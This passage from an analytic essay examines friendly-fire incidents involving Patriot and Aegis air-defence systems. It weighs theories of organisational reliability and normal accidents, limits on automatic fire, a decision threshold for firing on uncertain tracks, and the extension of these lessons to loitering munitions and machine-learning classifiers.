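The rare-error problem counts against going much further. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by thousands to one, even a very accurate system will aim a sizeable share of its few shots at friendly aircraft. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, adds that a fault in one battery's software is likely to be in every other battery too, whereas people in the same situation may reach different conclusions. He cites estimates that rigorous testing can at best reduce software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per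 1,000 lines. Bode and Watts report that Patriot uses more than 3.5 million lines, which would contain roughly 350 to 1,750 errors at those rates. Most would be harmless, but the harmful ones are hard to identify in advance.

Scharre's example of a person catching a machine's mistake is a Cold War false alarm, included here for comparison because nobody fired. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches. Petrov knew what a real attack would probably look like, which the satellites could not measure.

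A supporter of automation could answer that people are less varied than Scharre suggests. In 2003, two Patriot batteries and their coordination centre all mistook the same false missile for a real one. The wingman over Iraq in 1994 fired because his leader had. Soldiers with the same training and the same data will often make the same mistake, so a second person helps most when he knows something the first does not. The record is therefore better evidence for automating particular checks, such as a warning that IFF has failed, than for removing the person who approves the shot.

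### Good organisations and normal accidents

Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) contrasts Patriot with Aegis. Aegis operators write and test the "doctrines" that tell the system what it may do automatically, so they understand its behaviour almost as programmers would. The Navy's approach also draws partly on SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme. The Army instead taught Patriot crews drills and told them to trust the system.

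This contrast draws on research into high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work for long periods with few serious accidents. Hawley cites the organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, and gives air traffic control, nuclear submarines and carrier flight decks as examples. Members of these organisations try to catch small errors before they grow, and stay wary even when all seems well. Hawley judged in 2017 that Patriot units had never met this standard. He also thought the standard was hard to reach, because people struggle to stay wary and some of these organisations have had to build cultures that clash with those of their parent services.

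The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. He argued that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next before anyone can react. He called the results "normal accidents".

His textbook case is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal shut off two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed it. A pressure-release valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed. All these failures took effect within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

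Scharre considers both Patriot shootdowns normal accidents. The F/A-18 case fits that description well, because interference, automatic mode and launchers on standby combined in a way that the tactical director apparently did not expect. The Tornado case fits less well, because exercises had repeatedly exposed the weakness of Mode 4 and the Army's own tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Scharre himself writes that the IFF failure and the crew's excessive trust were preventable. Since these faults were already known, the accident is at least as much a sign of neglect as of inevitability. Perrow's supporters could reply that every complex system has many known faults, and that people can pick out the important ones only after an accident.

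*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that both theories start their explanations too late. It traces military accidents to decisions made decades earlier, when armed forces left software to contractors and limited eventual users' input. Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns are among its four cases. The explanation fits Vincennes's display, which left operators to work out whether an aircraft was climbing. It would also fit Gettysburg if Eyer is right that engineers rushed the cruiser's software into service.

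The Gettysburg case seriously weakens the contrast between Aegis and Patriot. An Aegis crew did not know that their identification equipment was failing, accepted a false description of two jets and did not speak up forcefully enough. Vincennes was also an Aegis ship, so the system's record was already flawed in 2018. Gettysburg was also guarding an aircraft carrier, and carrier flight decks are on Hawley's list of highly reliable workplaces. High reliability therefore seems to depend on a particular team at a particular time, rather than on its equipment or its proximity to a reliable crew.

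The idea that organisation matters still holds, but it risks becoming circular. If Aegis crews count as highly reliable until one of them shoots down a friendly aircraft, no accident could disprove the theory. A fair test would judge the organisation before an accident. On Gettysburg there was plenty of evidence to judge, including the shortened group exercise and the IFF faults that nobody had properly reported. An inspector could have predicted trouble from these facts without knowing what form it would take.

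If Eyer is right about the messages stuck inside Aegis, Perrow's theory also explains why several of Gettysburg's safeguards failed together that night. This would be a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards that look independent. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, a tsunami similarly knocked out 12 of 13 backup generators. More training would not have made Aegis's channels independent of each other, but a habit of asking by voice would have given the crew a channel that did not run through the computer.

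### Limits on target, place and time

In his argument about operational risk, Scharre asks how much damage a weapon could do before a person corrects it, regardless of how often it makes mistakes. That depends on the weapon's warhead, rate of fire, ammunition supply and range, and on how long people take to notice an error and stop it. If a system engages one target every ten seconds and its crew need 40 seconds to intervene, it can make about four wrong engagements, provided it has enough missiles.

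Two weapons that attack radars show how flight time and search area affect the risk of hitting the wrong target. A pilot fires HARM, a missile, at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. Harpy, a drone, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dives into a radar it finds. Even if both had the same flaw in recognising targets, Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find a wrong target. A drone that carried several missiles could repeat the error until it had fired them all.

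No known friendly-fire incident has reached the scale that Scharre fears, with many weapons attacking their own side at once. Echo Battery came closest. Its screen showed fifteen false missiles together, but the crew did nothing. If the launchers had been ready and in automatic mode, the accounts give no reason to think that the system would have stopped after firing at one or two of them.

The obvious objection to close human supervision of such systems is that it is too slow against large attacks. According to Defense One (2015), the need for speed had already led at least 30 countries to deploy defences with supervised automatic modes. An operator who needs ten seconds to check a track can check only six in a minute, which is too few if 20 missiles arrive in that time. Even Hawley, a critic of Patriot, accepts automatic fire against such attacks.

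One response is to allow automatic fire only against targets that require it. The US Army has done this with a manual that, as quoted by Brookings, requires manual mode against aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles to reduce fratricide, while crews typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. But this restriction protects only aircraft that the computer classifies as aircraft. The Tornado appeared on the screen as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so both would have fallen into the categories that crews still normally leave to the computer.

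Limits on place and time do not share this weakness. Commanders could limit automatic fire to a few minutes at a time, in a sector that friendly aircraft have left, after a separate sensor has confirmed a launch. The sensor has to be separate because fifteen false symbols on one battery's screen look like a mass attack. These limits might have saved the F/A-18, but they would not have saved the Tornado if the Patriot crew approved the shot, as most accounts suggest, or the jet that Gettysburg's captain chose to engage.

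### When firing on weak evidence saves lives

Crews who fire at anything they cannot identify may look reckless, but a simple calculation can justify them. Let p be the chance that a track is hostile, F the number of people a wrong shot would kill and M the number who would die in a missed attack. If the crew fire, the expected number of deaths is (1 − p) × F, since people on their own side die only if the track is friendly. If they hold fire, it is p × M. Firing leads to fewer expected deaths when

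p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a jet has two crew and a missed attack would kill 37 people, as on USS Stark, the threshold for firing is a 2 ÷ (2 + 37), or about 5%, chance that the track is hostile. An air-defence crew who were 90% sure that the track was friendly should therefore still fire. This answer depends heavily on what else the track might be.

| If the track is not hostile, it is | Deaths from a wrong shot | Deaths from a missed attack | Fire if the chance that it is hostile exceeds |
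|---|---|---|---|
| An uncrewed drone | 0 | 37 | 0% |
| A two-seat jet | 2 | 37 | 5% |
| Two Black Hawks, as in 1994 | 26 | 37 | 41% |
| An airliner, as in 1988 | 290 | 37 | 89% |

The calculation supports fairly permissive orders when only military jets are flying, and very strict ones near an airport. Nine of Patriot's eleven engagements in 2003, or 82%, were against real missiles, far above 5%. Real missiles made up a smaller share of all the missile symbols on the screens, because crews ignored many of the false ones, but that share could have been far below 82% and still have favoured firing.

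However, the rule assumes that a shot always stops a real missile. If a shot can fail, M must be multiplied by the chance of success. Bode and Watts report that official figures credited Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia in 1991, while a congressional investigation put its success at under 9% overall. For the jet and the ship above, a 79% success rate gives a threshold of about 6%, and a 9% rate gives a threshold of about 38%. A crew that overestimates its weapon will therefore fire on evidence that is too weak.

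The rule also covers only two choices, but a crew can often wait. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the track is hostile. Firing at once leads to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 expected deaths. If a short delay would show whether the track is hostile, but carries a chance c of letting a real missile through, waiting leads to 0.2 × c × 37, or 7.4c, expected deaths. Waiting is better as long as c is below about 22%. So even when the chance that a track is hostile is well above the threshold for firing, a crew can do better by spending a few seconds asking someone.

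Consequences other than deaths also matter. At the 5% threshold, a crew would shoot down more than 18 friendly jets for each real attack they stopped, and no air force would keep flying at that rate of loss. After only two shootdowns in 2003, the Air Force took away Patriot's authority to fire, which left troops with less protection from missiles. The F-16 pilot who attacked a battery may have done so because he feared it. The rule also assigns no value to an uncrewed drone and leaves out the legal duty to protect civilians, which applies regardless of how many deaths are expected on each side.

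The hardest number to know is p, the chance that a track is hostile. Gettysburg's crew believed that all their aircraft had landed, which would have made p seem close to 1. A crew that applies the rule perfectly can still shoot down a friendly aircraft if its estimate of p is wrong.

In a passage that Brookings quotes, Lewis argues for "tactical patience", which would raise the threshold for firing. If commanders put a machine at risk instead of people, it can move closer and look again before anyone fires. M in the formula then falls towards zero, so the crew should fire only when they are nearly certain. This would suit an uncrewed ship or drone defending itself, but a battery protecting a camp full of soldiers cannot use tactical patience in the same way.

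### From air defence to offensive weapons

Bode and Watts have since turned to loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the British parliament described a report they were preparing on these weapons. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, which cites their 2023 work, notes that some loitering munitions use AI to help recognise targets, generally from images. People usually approve the attacks, but the weapons appear able to attack without that approval.

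The case for firing quickly in air defence mostly does not apply to planned attacks. An air-defence crew who wait may die, whereas a team planning to attack a parked vehicle can usually look again in ten minutes. Nominal human approval is therefore harder to excuse in an attack than in defence. Some attacks are urgent, such as one on a mobile launcher that is about to fire. Commanders who want more targets each day can also create time pressure.

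Scharre's concern about damage applies more strongly to offensive weapons, because they search for targets, while Phalanx attacks what comes towards its ship. He points out that an armed drone on patrol in a crisis could start hostilities that nobody had ordered. The lesson about silence also applies, because civilians on the ground carry no transponders, so a failure to identify someone as friendly is no evidence that the person is an enemy.

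The Patriot cases provide much less evidence about machine learning. Engineers wrote Patriot's criteria as rules, although Bode and Watts describe its algorithm as "trained on a data set" and Brookings uses Patriot to introduce the problem of poor training data. Patriot resembles a system trained on poor data only in that its rules were too broad for the war in Iraq. Learned software can fail in stranger ways. Scharre cites an experiment in which image-recognition networks labelled what looked to people like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. An operator would find such a mistake very hard to anticipate.

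Classifiers have improved since then, especially since 2025, but armed forces publish little about how well they perform in combat. Software that could always distinguish a jet from a missile would probably have saved the Tornado and Gettysburg's Super Hornet, and perhaps the F/A-18, if the radar was really following the jet. It would not have revealed who owned the border agency's drone in Texas, or that a helicopter from the same base was flying near Srinagar. Another agency or controller had to share that information. Better classifiers therefore weaken the lesson about crude criteria, but not the one about sharing information.

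More AI could even make sharing harder. CNA (2017) warned that advanced systems often fail to work together properly, which raises the risk of fratricide, and that autonomous systems could be more prone to this problem. CNA (2018) recommended several overlapping safety practices, so that no single check has to catch every error. An opponent's software adds a danger that the 2003 crews did not face. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Scharre compared future combat to stock trading, where computers act in milliseconds and have set off sudden crashes. He asked whether weapons reacting to one another could escalate into a "flash war" before people could stop them.

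### The missing numbers

To compare people with machines, or one organisation with another, a researcher needs four counts: hostile targets engaged, hostile targets missed, friendly aircraft hit and friendly aircraft spared. For Patriot in 2003, rough figures are available for all but the last. At least one friendly aircraft was spared, the Hornet that Alpha Battery held fire on. If Riggs's sources were right about Echo's fifteen symbols, the total is at least 16, compared with two friendly aircraft hit. A history that looks like a failure of supervision would then contain at least eight correct refusals to fire for every friendly aircraft hit. But Echo's crew refused because they distrusted every symbol, so those fifteen refusals are weak evidence of skill.

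The public evidence is worse for Aegis. The Navy has not published how many friendly tracks its crews in the Red Sea mistook for threats but did not fire on, so nobody can tell from public data whether the Gettysburg shootdown was a rare lapse in a good system or an example of a common problem. The total number of missiles fired would not settle the question, because ships that meet few friendly aircraft have few chances to hit one.

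The missing counts weaken some arguments more than others. They most weaken the case for automation, because successful intercepts are its best evidence and even the published success rates for 1991 range from under 9% to 79%. They also weaken Bode and Watts's claim about how often human control is nominal, because Bode and Watts studied only failures. Scharre's argument for limits depends least on the counts, because it concerns how bad an error could become, and a weapon's range, endurance and supply of missiles are easier to find out than its error rate.
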